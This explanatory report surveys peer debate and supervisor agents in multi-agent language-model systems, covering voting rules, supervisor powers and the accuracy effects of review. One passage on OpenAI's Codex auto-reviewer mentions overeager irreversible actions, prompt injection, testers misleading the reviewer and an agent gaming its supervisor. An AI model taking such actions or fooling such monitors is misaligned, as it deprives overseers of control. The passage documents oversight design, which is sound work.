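# Peer critique and hierarchical supervision in multi-agent AI systems

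## What are peer critique and hierarchical supervision?

Peer critique and hierarchical supervision are two ways of checking work inside a team of AI agents. In peer critique, agents of equal standing review one another's work, and none can force the others to accept its judgment. In hierarchical supervision, one supervisor agent reviews the other agents' work and has some power over it. Developers use both in systems that answer questions, write software or draft reports, usually hoping that a reviewer will catch what the author missed.

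An agent here is a language model running with its own instructions and its own context, which is the text it can currently read. Most agents also have tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a loop in which the model reads the history of its actions and observations, chooses an action, receives the result, adds it to the history and repeats. A single-agent system has one such loop, and a multi-agent system has several. An agent that criticises and rewrites its own draft ten times still counts as one agent, because the same loop produces both the draft and the criticism. Two copies of the same model count as two agents if each has its own instructions and history.

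### Three separate choices

The labels "flat" and "hierarchical" don't fully describe a team, because a builder can decide separately who reviews, how much force the review has, and how the team arrives at its final answer. A word problem from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) can serve as a small test case. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there in total? One copy of a 2023 ChatGPT model answers 225, and another gives the correct answer, 595.

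The reviewer could be the other copy, reading its peer's working as an equal, or a third agent whose job is to read both. If the reviewer points out that the first copy has miscounted the rubies, the remark is advice when the first copy may ignore it and an order to revise when the first copy must redo the sum. The reviewer could also change the answer from 225 to 595 itself, which is replacement.

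*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tests the difference between advice and orders by comparing two teams with the same five roles, including a Manager and a Critic who reviews drafts. In the flat team, the Manager can only comment. In the hierarchical team, it has loop-back authority, which lets it reject work and require the author to revise it, up to twice per run. The flat team has two designated reviewers but is still flat because no agent can give another a binding order. Even in the hierarchical team, a worker would face no penalty for ignoring the Manager's order, so any obedience comes from how the model responds to instructions.

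The final answer can come from a majority vote, in which the answer that most agents gave wins, or from consensus, where the agents talk until they agree. It can also come from a judge, an agent or person who only decides between arguments or answers that others present. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) uses a judge. Two agents argue opposite sides, and the judge ends the debate once it sees a correct solution, or extracts an answer from the record when the rounds run out. The judge cannot order either debater to change anything. A supervisor may also decide the outcome, but does not necessarily write it. In the hierarchical team of Agachan and colleagues, the Manager can send a report back, but the Writer writes the text that the team delivers.

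This report calls a review that turns a wrong answer into a right one a repair, and a review that turns a right answer into a wrong one a corruption. An agent conforms when it adopts the other agents' answer because they hold it, whether or not their argument is better. Conformity can lead to a repair or a corruption. A verifier is a check that does not depend on a model's opinion, such as a software test, a calculation or a look-up in a record. In the gem problem, a pocket calculator could verify the final sum.

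### Five arrangements

Kim and colleagues sort agent systems into five arrangements according to who sends messages to whom. "Orchestrator" is their word for the supervisor.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Model calls grow with |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The agent sees its own full history | *k* |
| Independent agents | No agent sees another's work; an aggregator collects the outputs | *nk* |
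| Centralised | The orchestrator sees every worker's findings; workers hear only from the orchestrator | *rnk* + *r* |
| Decentralised | Every agent sees every other agent's messages | *dnk* |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised form, with some direct messages between workers | *rnk* + *r* + *p* |

Here *k* is the number of reasoning steps each agent may take, *n* the number of agents, *r* the number of rounds the orchestrator runs, *d* the number of debate rounds and *p* the number of rounds of direct exchange between workers. The expressions give orders of growth and omit the single final call an aggregator may need.

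Independent agents don't critique one another, because they never read one another's work, even though they work on the same task and the system combines what they produce. If such a team beats a single agent, the gain comes from having made more attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for comparing such systems fairly, makes the same distinction. It counts a method as "more agents" only if at least one model call reads the output of another line of work, and it counts independent attempts followed by a mechanical vote as "more samples".

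The aggregator's method also matters. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, it joins the outputs end to end without voting on or comparing them, so an error in any one of them stays in the combined output. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) instead have a judge model pick the best of the independent answers. A poor score for "independent agents" in one study is therefore not evidence against voting in another.

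The decentralised arrangement is peer critique in the strict sense. It is called a debate when it runs over several rounds in which agents see one another's arguments and may revise their answers. Supervision is usually centralised, although the pattern of messages between agents is not enough to establish which agents have authority over others. In both of the teams that Agachan and colleagues compare, the workers read from and write to one shared record, so they have the same access to one another's output. The teams differ in whether the Manager can make a worker revise its output.

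### Debate to produce an answer, and debate to inform a judge

The word "debate" is used for two projects with different aims. Du and colleagues use debate to produce an answer. Copies of a model each answer a question, read the other answers and update their own, and the system returns whatever answer they settle on. Liang and colleagues have the same aim but add opposing sides, because a model that reviews its own draft tends to keep its first idea even when that idea is wrong, which they call "degeneration of thought". This kind of debate succeeds if the team's answer is right more often than an answer produced with less computation.

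Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, had proposed debate five years earlier for another purpose. Developers train AI systems partly by having people judge the systems' behaviour, which fails when a task is too hard for a person to judge. In the proposed game, two agents see a question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

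Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday destination. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a statement that a person can assess, rather than compare every destination in the world. This process favours the truth only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

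The paper also gives an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. A judge with modest computing power (polynomial time) can check proposed solutions to problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe to be much larger. For example, suppose the debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked to count the primes below some huge number. Alice states the total and the totals for each half of the range, and Bob points to the half where her figure is false. They repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. Human judges and trained models are far from perfect play, and the paper does not claim otherwise.

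The two projects differ in their rules as well as their aims. In the 2018 game, a debater who abandons its answer loses. If Alice says "no, Hawaii" halfway through, Bob wins. In the design of Du and colleagues, agents are meant to change their answers when a peer has a better one. The 2018 game is also mainly a training method. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the human's approval of an answer as allocating reward to the system that gave it. After training, the agents can answer without debating.

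Success also means something different in experiments where the judge lacks something the debaters have. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge lacks full access to the source material, which the debaters quote, and debate succeeds if the judge still reaches the truth. Debate could well help a poorly informed judge and still add nothing to a team whose members all hold the same evidence, so a result about one use should not be applied to the other.

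### What a claim of benefit has to beat

A team of agents makes more model calls than a single agent, and extra calls can raise accuracy even without any review. Comparing a debating team with one agent that answers once therefore mixes the effect of critique with the effect of added computation.

Self-consistency is the standard way to tell them apart. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) has one model answer the same question several times, with some randomness so that its reasoning varies, and takes the most common final answer. This is a majority vote among separate attempts by one model, but majority votes can also pool answers from different models or from agents with different instructions. The model need not be right more than half the time. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model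 is right on only 30% of attempts, but the correct answer still wins if the wrong answers are spread across many alternatives. If the errors are correlated, so that the attempts often make the same mistake on the same questions, the vote returns that mistake. The vote also depends on answers matching exactly, so, as Wang and colleagues note, the method applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set. A plain vote can't choose between two long reports.

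Another alternative to a team is a single agent that revises its own work. In Madaan, Tandon and colleagues' *Self-Refine* (2023), a model writes a draft, gives itself feedback and rewrites, up to four times. If a team does no better than this, the reviewer did not need to be a different agent. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues warn that some earlier studies used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, but systems in use don't have that answer. Huang and colleagues use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision in which the model relies only on its own judgement.

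All of these comparisons need an equal budget, meaning each method may use the same number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) or model calls. Du and colleagues compare a debate among three agents with a majority vote of three responses. Huang and colleagues point out that three agents that each answer once and then revise twice produce nine responses, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote of nine.

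Even nine may be too few, because debaters also spend tokens reading each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many single-agent samples cost as many tokens as one debate in which each agent reads its peers' latest messages:

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

*K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds including the initial answers, and *r* is the fraction of one sample's tokens that are in the answer rather than the prompt. With three agents, three rounds and answers as long as the prompt, the formula gives 9 + 6 = 15 samples.

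The same framework lists six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, waiting time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools or verifiers. Published studies equalise different ones. Tran and Kiela give the single agent and each team the same number of thinking tokens, divided among the team's members. This leaves out the tokens the team uses to read prompts. Kim and colleagues match the maximum number of reasoning steps.

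No experiment can hold all six resources equal, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asks researchers to declare in advance which ones they match. Under the proposed rule, anyone who claims that communication helped must beat a baseline that used at least as much of those resources. A baseline that used no more of them and did as well is enough to reject the claim.

### Origins

Researchers studied how to organise groups of software agents long before language models existed. As Agachan and colleagues recount, the Contract Net protocol of 1980 allocated tasks by negotiation instead of command, and Horling and Lesser's 2004 survey compared hierarchies, coalitions, teams and federations and found none that is best everywhere. Papers by Du and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues introduced debate among language models in May 2023, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, still presents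 them side by side. Frameworks such as MetaGPT and AutoGen popularised teams with specialised roles, and surveys now treat direction by a Manager as the default. The older results may not apply to these teams. In the earlier systems, a programmer fixed how each component would respond to an order, whereas an order to a language model also changes the text the model then writes.

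## How does a group of peers settle a disagreement?

Suppose three agents are asked "Which city is the capital of Australia?" Agents 1 and 2 answer Sydney, and Agent 3 correctly answers Canberra. None of them can overrule the others, so the team needs a procedure that turns three answers into one. A current model would rarely miss this question, but agents do share mistakes on harder ones, and the procedures work the same way there.

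### The standard debate protocol

Most later work builds on the protocol of Du and colleagues:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. The system copies each agent's response, including its reasoning, into the other agents' prompts.
3. Each agent writes a new response in light of what it has read.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. The system returns the answer that most agents now give.

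Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, state the protocol formally, with the closing vote included. In a notation adapted from theirs, *x* is the question, *aᵢ* is agent *i*, and *gᵢ*(*r*) is that agent's response in round *r*:

*gᵢ*(0) = *aᵢ*(*x*)

*gᵢ*(*r*) = *aᵢ*(*x*, *G*(*r* − 1)) for *r* = 1, …, *R*

*v* = the most frequent value of ans(*gᵢ*(*R*)) over all agents

*G*(*r* − 1) is the full set of responses from the previous round, and ans() extracts the final answer from a response. *R* counts only revision rounds, so a debate with *R* = 2 has three rounds in the earlier cost formula, which also counts the first answers as a round.

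Du and colleagues' prompt shows each agent the other agents' solutions and asks for an updated answer, "using the opinion of other agents as additional advice". No step requires a written criticism, so an agent may examine its peers' reasoning or simply notice how many of them disagree with it. The agents are not required to agree either, but in those experiments, which used a 2023 ChatGPT model, they almost always converged on one answer, which was sometimes wrong. Prompting agents to keep their own solutions for longer slowed convergence and improved the final answers.

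In the capital question, a vote straight after step 1 returns Sydney by two to one. After one round of debate, the result depends on who switches. Let *p* be the chance that an agent with the wrong answer moves to the right one, and *q* the chance that the agent with the right answer moves to the wrong one. If the agents switch independently and nobody proposes a third city, the closing vote returns Canberra with probability

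(1 − *q*)(2*p* − *p*²) + *qp*²

The first term is the probability that Agent 3 keeps its answer and at least one of the others switches to it. The second is the probability that all three switch sides. If each agent adopts the majority answer, then *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, and the team unanimously answers Sydney. If the argument for Canberra is more persuasive, say with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1, the team answers correctly 79% of the time.

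The same willingness to switch can also lead agents away from a right answer. When two agents start out right and one wrong, a vote is always right, but a debate with the same values of *p* and *q* is right only 92% of the time. Debate therefore helps with a shared error only if a good argument from one agent usually outweighs the same wrong answer from the other two.

In published examples, peers sometimes outvote a lone correct agent and sometimes adopt its answer. Nguyen and colleagues show three copies of a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, working out 27 + 6 × 15 + 7 − 0 ÷ 22. Two copies leave out the 7 and answer 117, while the third gives the correct 124. After a standard debate the two still answer 117, and they win the vote. In an example from Du and colleagues, three agents answer a puzzle about a cube with 18, 1001 and 31. After one round, all three give the correct answer, 31. In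 this second case the two wrong agents had also disagreed with each other, so there was no majority to follow, but two examples can't show that this made the difference.

### Variants of the protocol

In the design of Liang and colleagues, the debaters start with assigned sides and a judge decides the result at the end. The second debater is prompted to disagree with the first and give its reasons and its own answer. The two speak in a fixed order, and each sees everything said so far. In the capital question, one agent would have to argue against Sydney even if every copy of the model would have answered Sydney on its own. The judge could choose Canberra without a majority for it, so the result would depend on how well the judge weighs arguments.

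Liang and colleagues illustrate this by asking how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle three times as wide. The intuitive answer is three. The opposing debater pointed out that going around the larger circle adds a turn, and the judge accepted its answer of four.

Liang and colleagues limited debates to three rounds, but most ended after one. Forcing GPT-3.5 debaters to continue made their translations worse. Telling debaters to disagree on every point also worked less well than a milder instruction. Human raters gave the translations 3.69 out of 5 with two debaters and 3.49 with four. Liang and colleagues attribute this drop to the 2023 models' difficulty with long texts, so it may not occur with newer models. *Agentic Large Language Models* also mentions ChatEval, where a panel of agents with different assigned roles debates the quality of a piece of text.

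The protocol can also make criticism explicit. Each agent reviews its peers' solutions, attaches a confidence score to each review, and reads the reviews of its own solution before revising it. Confidence can also affect the team's decision. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes ReConcile, a system from 2023, as a hybrid of voting and consensus in which agents refine their answers with confidence weighting until they agree. If the three agents in the capital question weighted their votes by confidence, one Canberra vote of 0.9 would beat two Sydney votes of 0.4 each.

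Using confidence to settle a disagreement only helps if the agents that are right are also more confident. Du and colleagues found that agents reported high confidence in every answer when asked directly. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that estimates confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words and passes on only the more confident half of the responses. It did worse on average than standard debate on three of their four models.

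Sparse communication connects each agent to only some of its peers, so each has less to read. In the capital question, Agent 3 might then see one Sydney answer instead of two, and one of the others might see only Canberra. The result depends on who is connected to whom, which the builder has to fix before knowing who is right. With four agents, Nguyen and colleagues measured average accuracies of 53.9%, 58.8%, 70.3% and 69.1% for sparse debate on their four models, against 52.9%, 54.3%, 72.2% and 68.9% when every agent read every other. The second model shows the largest gain, but its single-agent score, which communication can't affect, also differed by 3.5 points between the two sets of runs, so differences of this size could well be noise.

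### Passing on only some of the messages

Nguyen and colleagues propose a method that selects which messages to pass on in each round. An extra language model, the filter, reads all the responses along with the majority answer from the previous round. It returns the ID numbers of the agents whose responses differ most from one another and from that majority. The system then passes on the chosen responses word for word, so the filter can't distort them. If the filter selects no responses, the system passes on all of them. Each response carries an uncertainty score, and every agent also receives the previous majority answer.

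In the capital question, the filter would ideally show the two Sydney agents only the case for Canberra, since they would learn nothing new from a second Sydney answer. This is what happened in the arithmetic example, where the filtered debate ended on 124. But the filter selects for difference without checking correctness, so it gives the same help to a lone agent with a wrong answer.

Nguyen and colleagues justify the selection with a formula for how much information *N* similar responses hold. If any two responses have correlation *ρ*, averaging all *N* is only as good as averaging

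*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, three agents are worth 1.5 independent agents, and no number of agents is worth more than two. The formula explains why near-copies add little. It doesn't show that the dissenting response is the one to trust, because it assumes that every response is right on average, and two agents that both believe in Sydney break that assumption.

With four agents, the filtered debate beat standard debate on all four small models tested (1.5 to 8 billion parameters), with average gains over six tasks of 3.0, 9.7, 2.1 and 2.2 points. Each debate method's score comes from the better of two rounds, which somewhat inflates the scores because a real system would have to choose the round in advance.

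It is less clear that selecting messages that disagree produced the gains, because most of the improvement on arithmetic with the 3-billion-parameter model did not depend on it. Standard debate scored 46.3% on this task and the full method scored 79.7%. The method still scored 73.0% when its filter kept the most similar responses instead, and 75.3% when it kept the most certain ones.

The filter also reduced the number of messages only modestly, keeping between 68% and 94% of them. It has to read every message first, and each round took 3 to 14% longer.

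### Closing rules

A team still needs a rule for ending the discussion. The easiest is to count the agents' answers, as Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm does, breaking ties at random. In Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments, the agents instead see all the final solutions and vote on them, and may vote for their own. The table applies both approaches to the capital question, assuming no agent has changed its mind.

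| Rule | What the agents do | Tie or deadlock | Capital question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of answers | Nothing more | Random choice | Sydney, 2 to 1 |
| Simple vote | Pick one solution | Another round, then a new vote | A 1–1–1 tie if each agent picks its own |
| Ranked vote | Rank all solutions; the best total rank wins | As above | Sydney, if Agents 1 and 2 both rank Canberra last |
| Approval vote | Approve any number of solutions | As above | A tie if everyone approves everything |
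| Cumulative vote | Divide up to 25 points among the solutions | As above | Depends on how they spread their points |
| Majority consensus | Agree or disagree with the previous message, until more than 50% agree | Discussion continues | Sydney, once Agents 1 and 2 agree |
| Supermajority consensus | The same, until more than 66% agree | Discussion continues | Sydney, once Agents 1 and 2 agree |
| Unanimity | The same, until all agree | Discussion continues | No answer until somebody gives in |

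The simple vote can end in a tie because the two Sydney solutions are listed separately. Cumulative voting can even favour Canberra for the same reason. If Agents 1 and 2 both give each Sydney solution 10 points and Canberra 5, while Agent 3 gives all 25 to Canberra, Canberra wins with 35 points against 20 for each Sydney solution.

Voting on solutions also requires agents to make a second judgement, so an agent can vote against its own answer. In one discussion that Kaesberg and colleagues reproduce, three agents were asked where enclitics (a type of unstressed word) must appear in an English sentence. The accompanying text covered only Czech, so the correct response was that the text did not answer the question. Two agents gave that response, but all three then voted for the wrong answer of the third, which had the role of a linguist, whereas counting their original answers would have selected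 the correct response.

If a vote is still tied when the discussion reaches its limit of five turns, the system takes the solution of the agent that speaks first. This rarely happened with most voting rules, but approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases on one set of exam questions, because the agents tended to approve nearly everything.

Speaking order also matters under consensus. The first agent proposes a solution and the next one says whether it agrees. If Agent 1 proposes Sydney and Agent 2 agrees, the two of them form a majority of the three agents. They also form a supermajority, since two thirds is slightly more than 66%, and the two rules behaved almost identically in the experiments. If Agent 3 goes first and proposes Canberra, agreeable peers might accept that instead. Under unanimity, Agent 3 can block Sydney whatever the order, but the group will settle on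 Canberra only if Agent 3 is more stubborn than the others.

### Voting and consensus compared

Kaesberg and colleagues compared the four voting rules and three consensus rules on six tasks. Each team had three agents with expert roles that the model generated for the task, such as a choir conductor for a question about a concert hall. All agents in a team ran on either the 8-billion- or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from 2024. Agents voted after the third turn, whereas a consensus could end the discussion at any time. The table compares the average scores for each family of rules, excluding approval voting, with those of a single agent that reasons step by step. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on SQuAD 2.0, where answers get partial credit for overlapping words.

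| Task | 8B: single | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: single | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
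| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

On the smaller model, consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on the first three tasks, which Kaesberg and colleagues class as knowledge tasks. Voting led by 13.2 points on the other three, which they class as reasoning tasks. They suggest that consensus makes several agents check the same facts, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open, and they recommend choosing the decision rule based on the type of task.

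The evidence for that advice is weaker than the averages suggest. The largest gap, on the murder mysteries, arose because the smaller model failed to follow its instructions when it worked alone or under consensus. The larger model didn't have this problem, and consensus did slightly better there. Averaged over each group of tasks, the larger model's differences shrink to 4.4 points for voting and 0.7 for consensus. Most of the remaining difference comes from SQuAD 2.0, where voting led by about 13 points on both models, although consensus did better on the questions that have no answer in the text.

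The comparison also varies the length of discussion, not just the decision rule. With the smaller model, discussions averaged 3.38 rounds under voting and 1.42 under consensus.

The length of the discussion could also affect accuracy. Kaesberg and colleagues had three agents discuss StrategyQA questions for between one and ten rounds before a simple vote. Accuracy fell slightly as the number of rounds grew, although it jumped again at the tenth. With the discussion fixed at three rounds, accuracy rose slightly as they increased the number of agents from one to ten. They conclude that builders with spare computation should add agents before adding rounds.

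The best number of debate rounds seems to vary with the model and the task. Du and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic rose for the first four rounds and then levelled off. Nguyen and colleagues found that a second round of standard debate cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics from 60.0% to 50.2%, but raised that of another small model, Falcon3-7B, on formal logic from 51.6% to 57.7%.

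Independent first answers may matter more. In the default set-up of Kaesberg and colleagues, the first agent proposes a solution and the others respond to it, so in the capital question Agent 3 might see "Sydney" before it has written "Canberra". The agents often only refined the first proposal. Having every agent draft an answer alone, as the standard protocol does, raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.3 points on average. Letting agents see only one another's solutions from the previous turn, with no discussion, raised it by 7.4 points under the voting rules.

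Kaesberg and colleagues attribute these gains to more varied answers, but variety can't fully explain them. Prompting agents to be critical made their answers just as varied as banning discussion did, but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.

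## What can a supervising agent do with the work it reviews?

A team with a supervisor doesn't have to reach agreement, because the supervisor can decide what happens to a piece of work. Its authority varies between systems. Some supervisors can only comment, while others can return work for revision, replace it, escalate the decision to a person or stop the run.

### One task from assignment to answer

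McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give an example of a programming task that is easy to get subtly wrong. A user wants a Python function that opens the file at a given path, but only if the file is inside the folder "/safedir". With a supervisor and one worker, the task might go like this:

1. **Assignment.** The supervisor passes on the request and the criteria for judging the result. Here the criterion is simple, since no file outside the folder may open. It can be harder to state. Anthropic describes a team of planner, generator and evaluator whose builder first had to turn questions such as "is this design good?" into terms concrete enough to grade.
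2. **Work.** The worker writes a function that checks whether the path starts with "/safedir".
3. **Inspection.** The supervisor reads the code and perhaps runs it. It should notice that "/safedir-old/passwords.txt" also starts with "/safedir", so the function would open a file in a different folder. If several workers had submitted functions, the supervisor might instead simply side with the majority.
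4. **Decision.** The supervisor approves the function or uses one of its other powers.
5. **Delivery.** The user receives the approved version, or whatever version exists when the run reaches a limit.

| Power | What happens to the faulty function | What can limit the power |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | The worker reads about the problem and may ignore it | The worker's willingness to act |
| Return for revision | The worker must rewrite the check | A cap on the number of revisions |
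| Replace | The supervisor's own version goes to the user | Required evidence, such as a path that defeats the original check |
| Escalate | A person decides | Rules about which cases a person must see |
| Stop | The run ends without an approved function | A set number of rejections or failed attempts |

Few systems offer all of these. The supervisor in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) can approve a worker's latest step, offer guidance for the next one, correct the observation the worker has just received, or ask an assistant to verify something. Correcting an observation is a form of replacement, but it changes what the worker knows partway through the task rather than the final answer.

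### The powers and their limits

A comment only helps if the worker acts on it. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two teams built from the open model gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In one team, a reviewer could send an answer back, but its criticism arrived as separate advice and the worker could resubmit the same answer. In the other, three peers discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission. The reviewer's warnings were right more often than the peers' (86% versus 64%). But when a criticism was useful, the reviewer's team changed its answer only 33.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the peers. The reviewer's team also had lower final accuracy (85.2% versus 89.2%).

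Ignoring criticism can also protect correct answers. When the reviewer wrongly objected to a correct answer, its team kept the answer 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the peers. Requiring the worker to acknowledge each criticism backfired, and the share of useful criticisms that led to a changed answer fell to 17.5%. The worker could comply by acknowledging the problem without changing the answer. The two teams differ in several other ways, so ignored criticism may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

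Systems usually limit how many times a supervisor can return work. In the loop-back experiment of Agachan and colleagues, the Manager can return work twice per run. *ActuBench* (2026), a system that writes exam questions for actuaries, allows one repair. Its reviewer flagged about three in five questions, and roughly three quarters of those passed a second check after the repair. The system kept the rest, around one in six of all questions, but marked them as failed. Any system with a limit needs some rule like this, because otherwise the user can't tell approved work from work that reached the limit without approval.

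Replacement doesn't depend on the worker's cooperation, but it makes the supervisor's mistakes final. A builder can reduce this risk with a verifier. In the file example, the system might let the supervisor overwrite the function only if the supervisor supplies a path outside "/safedir" that the function opens. A test can quickly confirm this without relying on either agent's judgment.

OpenAI's supervisor for its coding agent, Codex, uses both escalation and stopping. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections it can use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the supervisor as a separate agent that approves or denies each action that would go outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 720 reached the supervisor, which approved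 713 and denied 7. The supervisor gives reasons for each denial. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The system also ends a run after repeated denials, to reduce the chance that Codex will game the supervisor.

A 99% approval rate is reassuring only if the reviewer denies the dangerous requests. In OpenAI's own synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as irreversible operations and unintended data transfers. It denied 99.3% of harmful actions in prompt injection tests, where an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads. Testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and it never sees what Codex does inside the sandbox.

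Fixed rules can trigger escalation without relying on the supervisor to notice its own uncertainty. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) uses such rules for agents in companies. The system denies any action that a rule prohibits. It sends any other action to review if a rule requires it, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule covers the action.

A system that stops a run must still decide what to deliver. In one part of a benchmark that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines, the surrounding software, rather than an agent, produced the answer at the end of almost half of the runs. The supervisor in one of the systems, Magentic-One, can detect when a team is repeating itself without making progress. This detector fired in a good share of the runs, so noticing that a run is stuck evidently isn't enough to rescue it.

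### When review improves accuracy

Suppose a worker is right with probability *p*. The supervisor corrupts right answers with probability *f* and repairs wrong ones with probability *r*. The final answer is right if the worker was right and the supervisor left the answer intact, or if the worker was wrong and the supervisor repaired it:

final accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

To use invented numbers, suppose a supervisor corrects 40% of a worker's wrong answers (*r* = 0.40) and spoils 10% of its right ones (*f* = 0.10). A worker that gets 70 out of 100 questions right loses 7 right answers and gains 12, so its accuracy rises to 75%. A worker that gets 90 right loses 9 and gains only 4, so its accuracy falls to 85%. The same supervisor harms the better worker because that worker has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil.

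Review raises accuracy when repairs outnumber corruptions:

(1 − *p*)*r* > *pf*, which is the same as *p* < *r* / (*r* + *f*)

In the illustration, the break-even point is 0.40 / 0.50, or 80%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derive an equivalent formula for models that review their own answers. They tested models that are now old and found cases on both sides of the break-even point. On school mathematics, Llama 3 8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1% after review, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo made only 3.2% of its right answers wrong, but it also corrected only 23.9% of its wrong ones, which puts its break-even point at about 88%. Review can still help a strong model, as it did with Llama 3 70B, which rose from 90.7% to 92.7% because it corrected nearly half of its errors.

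The formula is arithmetic, so it holds for any measured rates, but values of *f* and *r* measured with one worker may not apply to another. A better worker's remaining errors may well be harder to spot, which would lower *r* and make review less worthwhile than the formula predicts from the first worker's rates.

Raising *r* without raising *f* is also hard. When prompted to look for errors, Llama 3 8B repaired 49% of wrong answers instead of 29%, averaged over three tasks, but it also spoiled 32% of right answers instead of 9%. On those averages, the stricter prompt lowers the break-even point from 76% to 60%, so it would harm workers with accuracy between those two figures, which the milder review would help.

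*Who Should Verify?* (2026) points out that if the supervisor's answer always replaces the worker's, the gain in accuracy is the worker's error rate minus the supervisor's. The supervisor's error rate has to be measured on answers it gives after reading the worker's, because a plausible wrong draft might mislead a supervisor that would have answered correctly alone.

More rounds of review don't avoid the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated self-correction with the same rates in every round. Whatever the starting accuracy, it approaches the break-even point, *r* / (*r* + *f*). In the illustration, the weaker worker's accuracy rises from 70% to 75% and then 77.5%, while the better worker's falls from 90% to 85% and then 82.5%, so both approach 80%. Real rates probably change between rounds, since errors that survive one review are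 likely to be ones the supervisor can't detect. Still, a cap on revisions may protect a strong worker's answers as well as save money.

### Finding errors and fixing them

When the supervisor can only return work for revision, *r* and *f* also depend on how well the worker revises it. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) treats each rate as a product of two probabilities. The repair rate, *r*, is the chance that the review flags a wrong answer times the chance that the revision corrects it. The corruption rate, *f*, is the chance that the review flags a correct answer times the chance that the revision makes it wrong.

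Tanveer (2026) measured all four parts in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers then accepted or rejected the same 100 answers, and each rejection gave the worker one chance to revise.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Repaired | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Spoiled | Final accuracy |
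|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's own model | 41 | 9 | 18 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The reviewer that used the same model as the worker found the most errors, but it also rejected a third of the right answers, 18 in all. This did little damage only because the worker kept its original answer in 15 of those cases. In the other three, it switched to a wrong answer. If it had done so in all 18, accuracy would have fallen to 43%. The weakest reviewer, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, changed no final answers and doubled the number of tokens used.

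The advantage of gpt-oss-20b is less certain than it might appear from the table. Its reviews gave a statistically significant improvement over no review, but not over review by the worker's own model. It spoiled none of 52 right answers, but its true corruption rate could still be around 5%. However, 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, so it might have caught more errors with a better connection to the system.

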